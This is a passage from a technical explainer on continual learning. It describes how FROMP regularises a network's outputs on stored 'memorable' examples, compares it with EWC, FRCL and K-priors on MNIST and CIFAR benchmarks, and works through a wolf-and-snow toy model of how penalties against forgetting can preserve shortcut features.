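$$L(\theta) = L_B(\theta) + \delta\sum_{x\in D_A}\left(f_\theta(x)-f_{\theta_A^*}(x)\right)^2$$

Here $f_\theta(x)$ is the network's output for input $x$, and $\delta$ sets the penalty's strength. In the rescaling example, the penalty is zero for the harmless move and $1.56\,\delta$ for the harmful one.

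Summing over $D_A$ would require the group to keep every daytime picture and compute the network's outputs and their derivatives for all of them at every training step. With all the old data at hand, the group could just as well use cumulative training. Earlier methods saved effort by penalising changes in outputs on a subset of old inputs, but according to Pan and colleagues they did not consistently beat penalties on weights. FROMP also uses a subset, but adds an easily computed rule for choosing the examples and a way of weighting the changes in their outputs. Both come from treating the trained network as a Gaussian process.

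### Turning the network into a Gaussian process

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. For any set of inputs, it gives a joint Gaussian distribution over the function's values. It is completely defined by its mean function $m(x)$, which is the best guess for the value at $x$, and its kernel $\kappa(x,x')$, which is the covariance between the values at $x$ and $x'$. The covariance describes how uncertain the values are and how much they vary together.

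A linear model is the easiest example. Let $f(x) = \phi(x)^\top w$, where $\phi(x)$ is a list of features of the input, and suppose we know the weights $w$ only up to a Gaussian with mean $\bar w$ and covariance matrix $V$. Then $f$ is a Gaussian process with

$$m(x) = \phi(x)^\top\bar w, \qquad \kappa(x,x') = \phi(x)^\top V\,\phi(x')$$

Two pictures with similar features have strongly correlated outputs, because the same uncertain weights produce both.

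A neural network is not linear in its weights, but it is nearly so for small changes around the trained weights:

$$f_\theta(x) \approx f_{\theta_A^*}(x) + J(x)\,(\theta-\theta_A^*)$$

$J(x)$ is the Jacobian, a row containing the derivative of the output with respect to each weight. It plays the part that the features play in the linear model. The Gaussian over the weights comes from a Laplace approximation, as in EWC. For a classifier with two classes its covariance satisfies

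$$V^{-1} = \sum_{x\in D_A}\Lambda(x)\,J(x)^\top J(x) + \delta I, \qquad \Lambda(x) = \sigma(f(x))\,[1-\sigma(f(x))]$$

where $\sigma$ turns the network's raw score into a probability, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\delta$ now stands for the strength of ordinary weight decay. The Gaussian process for the probability of "wolf" is then

$$m(x) = \sigma(f(x)), \qquad \kappa(x,x') = \Lambda(x)\,J(x)\,V\,J(x')^\top\Lambda(x')$$

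with everything evaluated at the old weights. Pan and colleagues took this conversion from earlier work by Khan and others. The mean is simply what the trained network predicts, so the only new information is in the kernel.

To save computation, FROMP keeps only the diagonal of $V$, one variance $v_i$ per weight:

$$\frac{1}{v_i} = \delta + \sum_{x\in D_A}\Lambda(x)\,J_i(x)^2$$

For a two-class network, the sum on the right equals $N_A F_i$, the number of old examples times the exact Fisher information from EWC. FROMP therefore computes EWC's importance scores, but uses them to estimate how uncertain each output is and how the outputs are correlated, rather than to anchor the weights. An output that depends mostly on unimportant weights gets a large variance, so FROMP lets it move more easily.

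### Choosing the memorable examples

After training on a task, FROMP computes $\Lambda(x)$ for every training example and stores the examples with the highest values. If the network gives a picture probability $p$ of being a wolf, $\Lambda$ is $p(1-p)$, the same formula as the Fisher value of the one-weight model. So the stored pictures are the ones closest to the network's decision boundary. On MNIST, they are mostly badly written digits.

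The argument for this ranking comes from linear regression with examples of different reliability, where the best weights minimise

$$\sum_i \Lambda_i\left(y_i-\phi(x_i)^\top w\right)^2 + \delta\,\|w\|^2$$

Examples with a large $\Lambda_i$ have more influence on the solution, so storing them should help most to keep the solution from changing. $\Lambda(x)$ has the same role in the Gaussian process built from the network. With more than two classes, FROMP ranks examples by the sum of $p_c(1-p_c)$ over the classes, where $p_c$ is the probability of class $c$.

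The ranking takes very little compute, since it needs only one pass of the data through the network and a sort. It also ignores the labels, so a picture of a husky that the network confidently mistakes for a wolf gets a low score, while a borderline picture gets a high score whether or not the network classifies it correctly.

The ranking also doesn't account for how similar the chosen examples are. If pictures from one foggy morning are hard for the network to classify, the group may store ten nearly identical ones. An example's influence in a linear model depends on its features as well as on $\Lambda_i$. More careful selection methods use both, but they have to invert large matrices or search through many possible subsets.

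### Training on the new task

Let $m_s(\theta)$ be the list of the current network's predicted probabilities on the examples stored from task $s$, and $m_s^{\text{old}}$ the list of the old network's predictions on the same examples. FROMP minimises

$$L(\theta) = L_B(\theta) + \frac{\tau}{2}\sum_s\left[m_s(\theta)-m_s^{\text{old}}\right]^\top K_s^{-1}\left[m_s(\theta)-m_s^{\text{old}}\right]$$

where $K_s$ is the kernel evaluated at each pair of examples stored from task $s$, and $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty.

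The target in this loss is the old network's prediction, not the true label. Suppose a stored picture shows a wolf at dusk, and the old network gave it a 60% chance of being a wolf. Replay would push that figure towards 100%. FROMP's penalty is zero at 60% and grows in either direction, so it resists an improvement to 80% as much as a decline to 40%. If the old network had wrongly given 30%, the penalty would pull the new prediction towards 30%. The penalty also doesn't depend on why the network made a prediction, so it will protect one based on the snow.

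The matrix $K_s^{-1}$ makes some combinations of changes more expensive than others. Take two stored pictures that look much alike, with variances of 1 and a covariance of 0.9:

$$K = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.9\\ 0.9 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

If both predictions rise by 0.1, the product in the penalty is about 0.011. If one rises by 0.1 and the other falls by 0.1, the product is 0.2, nineteen times as much. With the identity matrix in place of $K$, it would be 0.02 in both cases. The two predictions are strongly correlated under the kernel, so the penalty counts a joint shift almost as a single change and is much larger when they move in opposite directions.

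The whole procedure for a sequence of tasks runs as follows:

1. After training on task A, compute the variances $v_i$, rank the training examples by $\Lambda$ and store the top $M$.
2. Before training on task B, record the current network's predictions on the stored examples, then compute the kernel matrix and invert it.
3. At each training step, add the gradient of the penalty to the gradient of the new task's loss, and hand the total to Adam, a standard optimiser.
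4. After task B, add its contribution to $1/v_i$ and store its own top $M$ examples. Then return to step 2 for the next task.

The targets are always the predictions of the most recent network. If the prediction for the dusk wolf slips from 60% to 55% during task B, FROMP then holds it near 55% during task C. Small losses can add up over a long sequence of tasks, and nothing in the stored examples would reverse them.

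### Approximations and cost

Pan and colleagues start from the same Bayesian idea as EWC, which uses the posterior after the old tasks as the prior for the new one. They then replace this prior over weights with a prior over the network's outputs on the stored examples. The two priors are not equivalent, because one cannot always write the prior over weights as a function of those outputs.

FROMP makes several simplifications to keep computation practical. It uses a single setting of the weights instead of averaging over many, as the full theory would. It ignores correlations between weights and between stored examples from different tasks. With more than two classes, it treats each class as a separate Gaussian process. It also holds the kernel fixed while the network trains on a new task, which assumes that the Jacobians do not change much.

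That last assumption resembles EWC's reliance on importance scores computed at a single point, but it matters less for FROMP. EWC never uses the old task's data again, so if its scores are out of date, the whole penalty is wrong. FROMP runs the stored examples through the current network at every step, so it measures the changes in their outputs directly, and an outdated kernel distorts only how those changes are weighted.

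This also accounts for most of the computation. With $M$ stored examples per task, $P$ weights and $t$ tasks, the penalty adds computation proportional to $MPt$ at every step. Inverting the kernels takes time proportional to $M^3t$, but only once per task. Splitting the kernel by task makes the inversion much faster. After nine tasks with 200 examples each, FROMP inverts nine 200 by 200 matrices (nine per class if there are several classes), which takes about an eightieth of the work of inverting one 1,800 by 1,800 matrix. FROMP computes the variances with a full pass through each new dataset, though a sample would do, as it does for EWC.

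### The 2020 results

Pan and colleagues tested FROMP on the two standard benchmarks made from handwritten digits. For Permuted MNIST, which shuffles the pixels, they trained a network with two layers of 100 units on ten tasks and stored 200 examples from each task. For Split MNIST, they used two layers of 256 units, stored 40 examples per task and gave the network the task's identity.

Most of the scores they compared FROMP against came from other papers. The scores for EWC and synaptic intelligence match those in *Variational Continual Learning* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2017), the paper that introduced VCL. Synaptic intelligence is another weight penalty, but it measures each weight's importance during training instead of afterwards. The scores for the improved version of VCL come from *Improving and Understanding Variational Continual Learning* (Swaroop, Nguyen and colleagues, 2019),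 and those for FRCL come from the FRCL paper by Titsias and colleagues.

| Method | Permuted MNIST (%) | Split MNIST (%) | Origin of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 84 | 63.1 | Nguyen and colleagues |
| Synaptic intelligence | 86 | 98.9 | Nguyen and colleagues |
| Improved VCL with stored examples | 94.6 | 98.2 | Swaroop and colleagues |
| FRCL | 94.3 | 97.8 | Titsias and colleagues |
| FROMP | 94.9 | 99.0 | Pan and colleagues |

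The 36-point gap between EWC and FROMP on Split MNIST seems to come mostly from a weak baseline, the 63.1% that Nguyen and colleagues reported for EWC. In *Three scenarios for continual learning* (2019), van de Ven and Tolias ran the same benchmark 20 times with a somewhat larger network and a search over $\lambda$. EWC scored 98.6%, and even training with no protection scored 87.2%. *Generalized Variational Continual Learning* (2020) reports 94.0% for online EWC. In the later comparison by van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, FROMP beat EWC only in the settings without task identity, and Pan and colleagues had not run Split MNIST in those settings.

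It is unclear why the old figure was so low. Nguyen and colleagues did search for a good $\lambda$ and found that a value close to 1 worked well. But the right value depends heavily on how one computes the Fisher information, so they may have searched the wrong range. Other baselines of that period also call for some caution, because Swaroop and colleagues raised VCL's score on Permuted MNIST from 90% to 93%, mainly by training for much longer and starting each task from better initial values. FROMP beats the improved version of VCL with stored examples by 0.3 points on Permuted MNIST.

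The benchmarks are also rather easy. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) calls Permuted MNIST an unrealistic best case for continual learning, and also describes tests that give each task its own output layer as flawed. Every image benchmark in the FROMP paper either is Permuted MNIST or uses a separate output layer for each task.

The most informative comparison with EWC is on Split CIFAR, a sequence of six tasks on small colour photographs. The network first learns the ten classes of CIFAR-10, then five groups of ten classes from CIFAR-100, with a separate output layer for each task. Pan and colleagues ran EWC themselves and copied only the figure for synaptic intelligence. FROMP stored 200 examples per task.

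| Training | Average accuracy after six tasks (%) |
|---|---|
| VCL with stored examples | 67.4 |
| EWC | 71.6 |
| Synaptic intelligence | 73.5 |
| A separate network for each task | 73.6 |
| FROMP | 76.2 |
| Joint training | 78.1 |

EWC did worse than training six separate networks, which cannot forget anything but also cannot learn from one another. FROMP beat the separate networks and came within two points of joint training.

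Pan and colleagues also split the result into forward and backward transfer. Forward transfer is the network's accuracy on a task just after learning it, minus the accuracy of a network trained on that task alone. Backward transfer is the change in a task's accuracy between learning it and the end of the sequence, so a negative value means forgetting. Both are averages over five tasks.

| Method | Forward transfer (points) | Backward transfer (points) |
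|---|---|---|
| FROMP | 6.1 | −2.6 |
| EWC | 0.17 | −2.3 |
| VCL with stored examples | 1.8 | −9.2 |

FROMP forgot about as much as EWC did, and its lead of 4.6 points in final accuracy came entirely from learning the new tasks better. Adding five sixths of both transfers to the separate networks' 73.6% gives 76.5% for FROMP and 71.8% for EWC, close to the measured accuracies. Holding outputs steady on a few examples seems to let a network learn new tasks better than anchoring its weights does, at the same level of forgetting. This is good evidence for the argument about equivalent weights, though it comes from one benchmark and one network.

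FROMP was also less sensitive to its settings. On Split MNIST, changing $\tau$ by a factor of ten had little effect on accuracy. FROMP also did well on most variations of the problem with points in the plane. It was less consistent with ten times as much data, averaging 96.9% with a standard deviation of 3 points, against 99.7% for joint training.

### What the selection and the kernel contribute

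To find out which parts of FROMP matter, Pan and colleagues replaced the memorable examples with random ones and the kernel with the identity matrix. The figures are average accuracies with the full memory of 200 examples per task, or 40 on Split MNIST.

| Stored examples | Kernel | Permuted MNIST (%) | Split MNIST (%) | Split CIFAR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 87.9 | 98.5 | – |
| Memorable | No | 94.6 | 98.7 | 75.6 |
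| Random | Yes | 94.6 | 99.0 | – |
| Memorable | Yes | 94.9 | 99.0 | 76.2 |

On Permuted MNIST, either improvement alone raises accuracy by almost seven points, and having both adds only 0.3 more. The formulas suggest why they overlap. With a single stored picture, the kernel is the number $\Lambda^2 JVJ^\top$. If training changes the network's raw score by a small amount $\Delta f$, the probability changes by about $\Lambda\,\Delta f$. The penalty is then

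$$\frac{\tau}{2}\,\frac{(\Lambda\,\Delta f)^2}{\Lambda^2JVJ^\top} = \frac{\tau}{2}\,\frac{(\Delta f)^2}{JVJ^\top}$$

and $\Lambda$ cancels out. Without the kernel, the penalty is $\tfrac{\tau}{2}\Lambda^2(\Delta f)^2$, so a picture the network classifies with 99% confidence counts about 1/640 as much as one at 50%. Most random examples are ones the network is confident about, so without the kernel they do little to resist small changes. Choosing uncertain examples solves the same problem in another way.

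The choice of examples matters most when the memory is small. With ten stored examples per task on Split CIFAR, memorable examples gave 70% accuracy and random ones 45%, though even 70% is slightly less than EWC achieved with no stored examples. The kernel made little difference on Split CIFAR. Its gain of 0.6 points is small compared with the standard error of 0.4 on each figure, and a longer sequence of 11 tasks gave similar results with and without it. For photographs, then, nearly all the benefit comes from the simple squared penalty on well-chosen examples.

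In the reviews NeurIPS published of *Continual Deep Learning by Functional Regularisation of Memorable Past* (2020), two reviewers asked whether random examples might be good enough. One of them later accepted that the gap between random and selected examples is obvious with a small memory. Another reviewer asked how reliable the ranking by $\Lambda$ is when the data distribution shifts, and was satisfied with the reply. However, the published paper does not test the network on data from a different distribution, which is where a shortcut would show.

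The reviewers also pointed out that FROMP needs both stored data and known boundaries between tasks. Pan and colleagues then added a way to detect the boundaries. Before training on each new batch, they compare the current network's predictions with those of the network saved after the previous task. The predictions differ a lot on data from the task in progress, but much less on data that neither network has seen. On Permuted MNIST, the method detected every task change with no false alarms.

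### FRCL, an earlier Gaussian-process method

FRCL is the earlier method closest to FROMP. It also makes a Gaussian process from a network and stores a few inputs, but it treats only the weights of the last layer as uncertain. The covariance between two outputs depends only on the inner product of their features in the last hidden layer, $\phi(x)^\top\phi(x')$. Pan and colleagues argue that this leaves out too much, since the weights in every layer are still uncertain early in the task sequence.

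FRCL also uses a different penalty from FROMP. For each old task, it stores a Gaussian distribution over the outputs at the chosen inputs, with mean $\mu$ and covariance $S$. During later training, it penalises the divergence between this distribution and the one that the current features imply before seeing any labels. That second distribution has a mean of zero and the current kernel as its covariance, so the penalty pushes the kernel towards $S+\mu\mu^\top$. FROMP's penalty directly compares new predictions with old ones, whereas FRCL's only requires the features to remain able to explain the old outputs. However, FRCL never updates the distribution it stored for a task, so its targets do not drift.

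FRCL chooses its inputs by starting from a random set and repeatedly trying swaps to find the set that best reconstructs the kernel over all the training data. This spreads the inputs out. On Permuted MNIST, when FRCL could store ten examples, the search consistently picked one of each digit, although it does not use the labels. FROMP's ranking does not tend to spread the inputs out, but it does not require a search.

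The advantage of careful selection again shrinks as the memory grows. With two examples per task on Split MNIST, FRCL scored 82.0% with chosen inputs and 59.8% with random ones. With 40, the scores were 97.8% and 97.1%. Titsias and colleagues also tried a harder sequence of tasks based on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets. With one stored example per character, FRCL scored 72.0%, while a simple form of replay with the same amount of memory scored 42.7%. EWC scored 67.3%, a figure Titsias and colleagues took from an earlier paper.

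### Why old predictions can replace labels

It may seem wasteful to aim for the old network's predictions when the true labels were once available. Khan and Swaroop (2021), two of the researchers behind FROMP, explain in *Knowledge-Adaptation Priors* why this can work. Their penalty, the K-prior, combines a term for outputs with a term for weights:

$$\mathcal K(\theta) = \sum_{x\in\mathcal M}\ell\left(\sigma(f_{\theta_A^*}(x)),\,\sigma(f_\theta(x))\right) + \frac{\delta}{2}\,\|\theta-\theta_A^*\|^2$$

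$\mathcal M$ is the set of stored inputs and $\ell$ is the usual classification loss, with the old prediction in place of the label. Now take logistic regression, where $f_\theta(x) = \phi(x)^\top\theta$, and let $\mathcal M$ contain all the old inputs. The gradient of the penalty is

$$\nabla\mathcal K(\theta) = \sum_x\phi(x)\left[\sigma(f_\theta(x))-\sigma(f_{\theta_A^*}(x))\right] + \delta(\theta-\theta_A^*)$$

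Adding and subtracting the true labels $y$ turns this into

$$\nabla\mathcal K(\theta) = \left\{\sum_x\phi(x)\left[\sigma(f_\theta(x))-y\right]+\delta\theta\right\} - \left\{\sum_x\phi(x)\left[\sigma(f_{\theta_A^*}(x))-y\right]+\delta\theta_A^*\right\}$$

The left bracket is the gradient of the old training loss at the current weights. The right bracket is the same gradient at the old weights, which is zero because training stopped at a minimum. So the penalty, which uses no labels, has the same gradient as the old training loss, and training with it gives the same result as joint training. The penalty also preserves whatever the model learned from the old data, including any shortcut.

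With a smaller memory, the error in the gradient comes from the inputs left out. Khan and Swaroop show that this error depends roughly on the sum of $\phi(x)\,\Lambda(x)\,\phi(x)^\top$ over those inputs, which gives a new reason for storing examples with a high $\Lambda$. The stored inputs need not be real examples, since the penalty uses only the old model's predictions for them.

The same derivation connects penalties on outputs to penalties on weights. If we replace each change in prediction with its linear approximation around the old weights, the K-prior becomes a quadratic penalty on the weights, like the one EWC approximates. Khan and Swaroop note that such a penalty cannot correct past mistakes, whereas with a K-prior we can change the stored inputs.

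In experiments on small problems, such as adding the digit 9 to a model that sorts handwritten digits into odd and even, a K-prior usually matched full retraining while storing 2–5% of the old data. It also beat replay on the same stored examples. With a larger network on CIFAR-10, however, it fell short of full retraining even with half of the old data in memory. The derivation does not hold for deep networks, because the derivatives of the outputs change with the weights and the two brackets no longer separate cleanly.

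The advantage over replay does not seem to be general either, since replay beat FROMP in van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias's comparison when the network was not given the task's identity. The advantage may come partly from Khan and Swaroop's choice to replay the examples with the highest $\Lambda$. A handful of borderline cases with hard labels is probably a poor summary of a task. FROMP also lacks the K-prior's term for the weights, so nothing restrains the network on inputs far from the stored examples.

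### Functional regularisation since 2025

Pan and colleagues left open whether their approach would work at the scale of ImageNet. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2025) partly address this in *Compact Memory for Continual Logistic Regression* by learning what to store instead of picking examples. Their memory consists of vectors in the network's feature space, each with its own weight. After each task, they adjust the vectors so that the new penalty's curvature matches the old penalty's curvature plus that of the latest task's loss. Matching the curvature is enough to reproduce the old loss exactly in linear regression, but only approximately in logistic regression.

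They divided ImageNet's 1,000 classes into ten tasks. With a memory of 0.3% of the data, or about four vectors per class, their method reached 60% accuracy, twice replay's accuracy. With 2%, it reached 74%, compared with 77.6% for joint training. But the method trains only the last layer, on top of a large, frozen pretrained network, so the features cannot drift. The replay and K-prior baselines stored random examples, so the comparison does not show whether learned vectors are better than memorable examples.

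Other recent work changes which output changes to penalise. *Catastrophic Forgetting is Low-Rank* (2026) argues that forgetting is concentrated in a few directions, those in which the old task's kernel is largest. The method records the network's outputs $f^{\text{ref}}$ on a set of probe examples at the end of each task and finds the $k$ leading eigenvectors $u_j$ of the kernel. It then adds the penalty

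$$\frac{\mu}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\left(u_j^\top\left[f(\theta)-f^{\text{ref}}\right]\right)^2$$

where $\mu$ is its strength. All other changes in the outputs are free.

This is nearly the opposite of FROMP's weighting. In the earlier example of two similar pictures, the leading eigenvector is the joint shift, so with $k = 1$ the newer method would penalise only the change that FROMP penalises least. FROMP applies a weaker penalty to changes that the old data left uncertain, while the newer method penalises the changes that further training is most likely to cause. Since the kernel hardly affected FROMP's accuracy on photographs, the 2020 results give little reason to prefer FROMP's weighting.

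*Continual Learning as a Multiphase Moving-Boundary Problem* (2026) also penalises output changes at chosen points, and describes FROMP as arguably the closest published method to that part of its own. It presents only a geometric rule for placing and weighting the points as new, not the penalty itself.

The tests have become somewhat harder too. *Continual Learning via Sequential Function-Space Variational Inference* (2023) added a version of Split MNIST with a single output layer and no task identity. *Catastrophic Forgetting is Low-Rank* runs each of its MNIST and CIFAR-10 sequences with both shared and separate output layers.

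Researchers have also started to apply the idea to large pretrained models, which often become less robust to unfamiliar data when fine-tuned for a particular task. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025) penalises changes to the model's outputs during fine-tuning, and reports that this preserves robustness without reducing accuracy on the task. The old behaviour is worth protecting here because it is sounder than what the model would learn from the new data alone.

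## Why protecting an old solution can protect its shortcut

EWC and FROMP can only help if the old network is worth keeping. Lesort (2022), in *Continual Feature Selection*, argues that weight penalties backfire when the network has solved its task with a shortcut. The weights that carry the shortcut strongly affect the network's predictions, so they have high Fisher information. The penalty therefore resists changes to those weights, and the network keeps a feature that fails at test time. Lesort argues this in a few sentences and does not test it on EWC. Gu and Shi later named the effect shortcut-induced rigidity.

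Lesort also questions a common assumption in continual learning, that training on a new task should never raise the loss on an old one. Researchers often say that two examples interfere when the gradients of their losses point in conflicting directions:

$$\nabla L(x_i,y_i)\cdot\nabla L(x_j,y_j) < 0$$

Two examples interfere when a small step that lowers the loss on one raises it on the other. Lesort argues that a network relying on a shortcut may have to get worse at its old tasks for a while before it can reach a better solution, so a method that avoids all interference could keep it relying on the shortcut.

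He cites Zhou, Vani and colleagues' *Fortuitous Forgetting in Connectionist Networks* (2022) to support the idea that forgetting can help. They repeatedly damaged a network, lowering its training accuracy but keeping it above chance, and retrained it each time. Resetting a random subset of the weights hurt accuracy on difficult or mislabelled examples more than on the rest. Repeatedly resetting the later layers gave better test accuracy on small image datasets than training for the same total time without resets. It also helped on Tiny-ImageNet, but not on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100.

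This is only indirect support for Lesort, because Zhou and colleagues wanted the network to lose memorised examples, not shortcuts, and they retrained it on the same data. In the wildlife group's daytime pictures, snow is the easy pattern and a husky on snow is the difficult example, so resets might erase what the network has learned about the exceptions and leave the shortcut in place. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) reports that an intermediate amount of forgetting can make training most efficient, but this finding is also about learning in general, not shortcuts.

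### Local spurious features

A feature can mislead a continual learner even if it would be harmless in joint training. *Spurious Features in Continual Learning* (Lesort, 2023) gives an example with two tasks. The first contains blue cars and yellow bikes, and the second contains yellow cars and blue bikes. Colour separates the classes perfectly within each task but carries no information about the class over both tasks. Lesort calls this a local spurious feature.

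His definition starts from $c(D,z,y)$, the correlation in dataset $D$ between the presence of feature $z$ and the label $y$. A feature is discriminative for $y$ if this correlation is much larger than the one with any other label. Let $T_t$ be the data of task $t$, with labels $\mathcal Y_t$, and let $C_T$ be the data of the whole sequence, with labels $\mathcal Y$. Then $z$ is a local spurious feature for $y$ in task $t$ if

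$$c(T_t,z,y)\gg c(T_t,z,y')\quad\text{for every other label } y'\in\mathcal Y_t$$

$$c(C_T,z,y)\not\gg c(C_T,z,y'')\quad\text{for at least one other label } y''\in\mathcal Y$$

The 2022 paper leaves out the negation in the second condition, which the 2023 version corrects. Lesort distinguishes these features from others by where they are discriminative:

| Feature | Within one task | Over the whole sequence | At test time |
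|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Spurious | Yes | Yes | No |
| Local | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |
| Local spurious | Yes | No | No |

While training on the first task, a learner cannot tell a good feature from a local spurious one, because the evidence against the spurious feature is in data it has not seen. By the time it sees that data, it may have lost the information it needs to use the evidence. Busch and colleagues point out that continual learners are generally designed to retain only what matters for their decisions, so a learner that solved its early tasks with shortcuts has probably not kept enough information to work out the true rule.

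Lesort tried to measure the damage from local spurious features separately from forgetting. He split four image collections (CIFAR-10 and sets of pets, flowers and birds) into five tasks with different classes. He trained a separate linear output layer for each task on top of a frozen pretrained network, then froze that layer so that nothing could be forgotten. He then compared the classifier's accuracy when it chose only among the right task's classes with its accuracy when it chose among all classes.

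The linear classifiers were much less accurate with all the classes. Choosing among more classes is harder anyway, so Lesort ran the same comparison with a classifier that assigns each image to the class with the nearest average features and does not select features. Its accuracy fell much less. Ignoring differences in the size of the output layers' weights and biases did not eliminate the gap. Lesort concludes that the linear classifiers had relied on local spurious features.

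The experiment usefully rules out forgetting, which researchers usually blame for this kind of drop. It also shows that classifiers trained one task at a time work badly together. Local spurious features are a plausible reason, but the experiment does not identify any feature that the classifiers used.

### Ten tasks with coloured squares

In his other experiments, Lesort added a shortcut deliberately. SpuriousCIFAR2 reduces CIFAR-10 to two classes, means of transport (cars, trucks, ships, aeroplanes and horses) and everything else. He added a 2-by-2-pixel square at a random position in each training image. Each class had its own colour of square, and he chose new colours for each of the ten tasks. The test images had no squares.

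After one task, the network was almost perfect on images with squares and close to chance on images without them. Over ten tasks, networks sometimes found a good solution but often lost it. Accuracy was so unstable that Lesort reported the average of the accuracies measured after each task instead of the final accuracy.

He compared plain fine-tuning, replay with 100 stored examples per class, and five methods designed to find features that predict the label in every environment. These invariance methods need data from several environments at once, so he replayed images from earlier tasks to provide it. When every training image had a square, three of the five (IB-ERM, GroupDRO and spectral decoupling) beat replay and fine-tuning, while IRM and IB-IRM did poorly. All the averages were below 70%, compared with 96.73% for a network trained without squares.

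He also lowered the share of images with squares to 75%, 50% and 25%. At these levels, fine-tuning and replay did best. Even at 75%, a quarter of the images had no square, so the network had to learn something about the objects to classify those images. Lesort attributes fine-tuning's good performance to every task containing all the features needed for the true rule. Forgetting an earlier task then does little harm, because the network learns the same rule again from the next one.

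Limiting each task to some of the ten original classes made little difference, at least with squares on 75% of the images. Dropout did not help. Starting from a network pretrained on CIFAR-100 helped a lot, presumably because its features already did not respond to small coloured squares. Lesort warns that this would probably not work as easily with more complex shortcuts, and it would not help in the wolf example if the pretrained network had a good feature for snow.

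These experiments show that replay can fail when the shortcut changes, and that a learner with no protection against forgetting can do well if the true rule is visible in every task. They do not include EWC, FROMP or any other penalty against forgetting, so they do not show whether a penalty would have made things worse. That question is easier to analyse in a small model.

### EWC in a model with two weights

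This example uses invented numbers and does not come from Lesort's papers. A logistic model classifies the wildlife group's pictures using two features. The true feature $x_c$ is 1 for a wolf and −1 for a husky. The shortcut $x_s$ is 2 if there is snow and −2 if there is grass. The model computes a score $f = w_cx_c+w_sx_s$ and assigns probability $\sigma(f)$ to "wolf". After training on the daytime pictures, its weights are $(w_c,w_s) = (0.5, 2)$, so it relies mostly on snow.

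| Picture | Score | Probability of "wolf" | $\Lambda = p(1-p)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf on snow | 4.5 | 98.9% | 0.011 |
| Husky on grass | −4.5 | 1.1% | 0.011 |
| Husky on snow | 3.5 | 97.1% | 0.028 |
| Wolf on grass | −3.5 | 2.9% | 0.028 |

Suppose that the two features agree in all the daytime pictures, as in the first two rows. The derivative of the score with respect to each weight is just the feature, so the exact Fisher values are

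$$F_c = \Lambda x_c^2 \approx 0.011, \qquad F_s = \Lambda x_s^2 \approx 0.043$$

EWC protects the shortcut weight four times as strongly as the true one, as Lesort's argument predicts.

In the night pictures, snow is uninformative. Let their loss be quadratic in $w_s$, with its minimum at 0 and curvature $h$. With EWC's penalty, the shortcut weight ends where

$$hw_s+\lambda F_s(w_s-2)=0 \;\Rightarrow\; w_s = \frac{2\lambda F_s}{h+\lambda F_s}$$

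Half of the old weight survives when $\lambda F_s = h$. With $h = 1$, this happens at $\lambda \approx 23$.

The harm also depends on the true weight, because the model gets a husky on snow right only if $w_c > 2w_s$. Suppose the night pictures alone would take $w_c$ to 3, also with a curvature of 1.

| $\lambda$ | $w_c$ | $w_s$ | Probability of "wolf" for a husky on snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 0.00 | 5% |
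| 10 | 2.75 | 0.61 | 18% |
| 23 | 2.50 | 1.00 | 38% |
| 100 | 1.70 | 1.63 | 83% |

The answer changes from "husky" to "wolf" at a $\lambda$ of about 33. At that point, accuracy on an unconfounded test with equal numbers of all four kinds of picture would drop from 100% to 50%, although the weights change only gradually. A network could therefore keep much of its old shortcut without losing accuracy, and then fail after a small increase in the penalty.

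The fourfold difference in importance comes from the sizes of the features, not from how much the model relies on snow, since $x_s^2/x_c^2 = 4$ whatever the weights are. A model with weights $(4.5, 0)$, which ignores snow, has the same Fisher values, and EWC would firmly hold its snow weight at zero. If the snow feature were only ±0.5 and its weight 8, the model would rely on snow as much as before, but the shortcut weight would get a quarter of the protection given to the true feature's weight. Lesort's claim is therefore most convincing for shortcuts with a large signal.

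A network with a reliable shortcut assigns high probability to its correct answers, which shrinks its importance scores. The empirical Fisher gives $F_s \approx 0.0005$ here instead of 0.043, so with $h = 1$, preserving half of the shortcut weight would take a $\lambda$ of about 2,070. With Liu and Chang's correction, $F_s$ rises to about 3.9, and a $\lambda$ of 0.26 is enough. A correction that helps EWC retain old tasks therefore also preserves more of the shortcut, unless the group lowers $\lambda$ to match.

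### Does the old task require the shortcut?

The model can classify the daytime pictures without using snow. Every one of them has a score of $w_c+2w_s$ or its negative, so the weights $(4.5, 0)$ give exactly the same predictions as $(0.5, 2)$. The model could therefore replace the shortcut with the true feature without doing any worse on the old task.

EWC penalises the swap only because it keeps just the diagonal of the Fisher matrix. The full matrix for these pictures is

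$$F = \Lambda\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\2&4\end{pmatrix}$$

and it penalises changes in $w_c+2w_s$ alone. The swap changes the weights by $(4, -2)$, which leaves that sum as it was, so the full penalty is zero. The diagonal penalty is about $0.17\lambda$.

*Forgetting is Everywhere* proves that exact Bayesian learners do not forget. Lesort argues for forgetting, but such a learner would not need to forget in this model, because the daytime pictures leave open whether the animal or the snow matters. Its posterior would preserve that uncertainty for the night pictures to resolve. EWC's diagonal approximation discards the connection between the two weights and penalises each one separately for moving from its old value.

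Ordinary training, however, may well cause some forgetting. Gradient descent on a picture of a wolf on grass moves the weights in the direction $(1, -2)$, which lowers $w_c+2w_s$ and slightly raises the loss on the daytime pictures. The dot product of the gradients for a wolf on grass and a wolf on snow is about −0.03, so the picture that reveals the shortcut counts as interference. A step in the direction $(2, -1)$ would correct the model without changing any of its daytime predictions. A method that strictly avoids interference can therefore still correct the model, but it must be able to find this direction.

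### FROMP and the exceptions

FROMP penalises changes in outputs, so it can allow the swap. If the group stores only a wolf on snow, the penalty is zero whenever

$$w_c+2w_s = 4.5$$

Storing a picture of a husky on grass gives the same condition. Training on the night pictures can then move the model all the way to $(4.5, 0)$ without any penalty.

Now suppose that the daytime batch also contains a few exceptions, such as a husky on snow. The model gives this picture a 97.1% chance of being a wolf, which is wrong but slightly less confident than its answer for a wolf on snow. Its $\Lambda$ is 0.028 compared with 0.011, so FROMP stores it first. Holding the model to its old output adds the condition

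$$-w_c+2w_s = 3.5$$

Adding the two conditions gives $4w_s = 8$, so only the old weights, $(0.5, 2)$, satisfy both. The picture therefore helps preserve the shortcut. Replay would instead have trained the model to label the same picture a husky, which could have corrected the shortcut.

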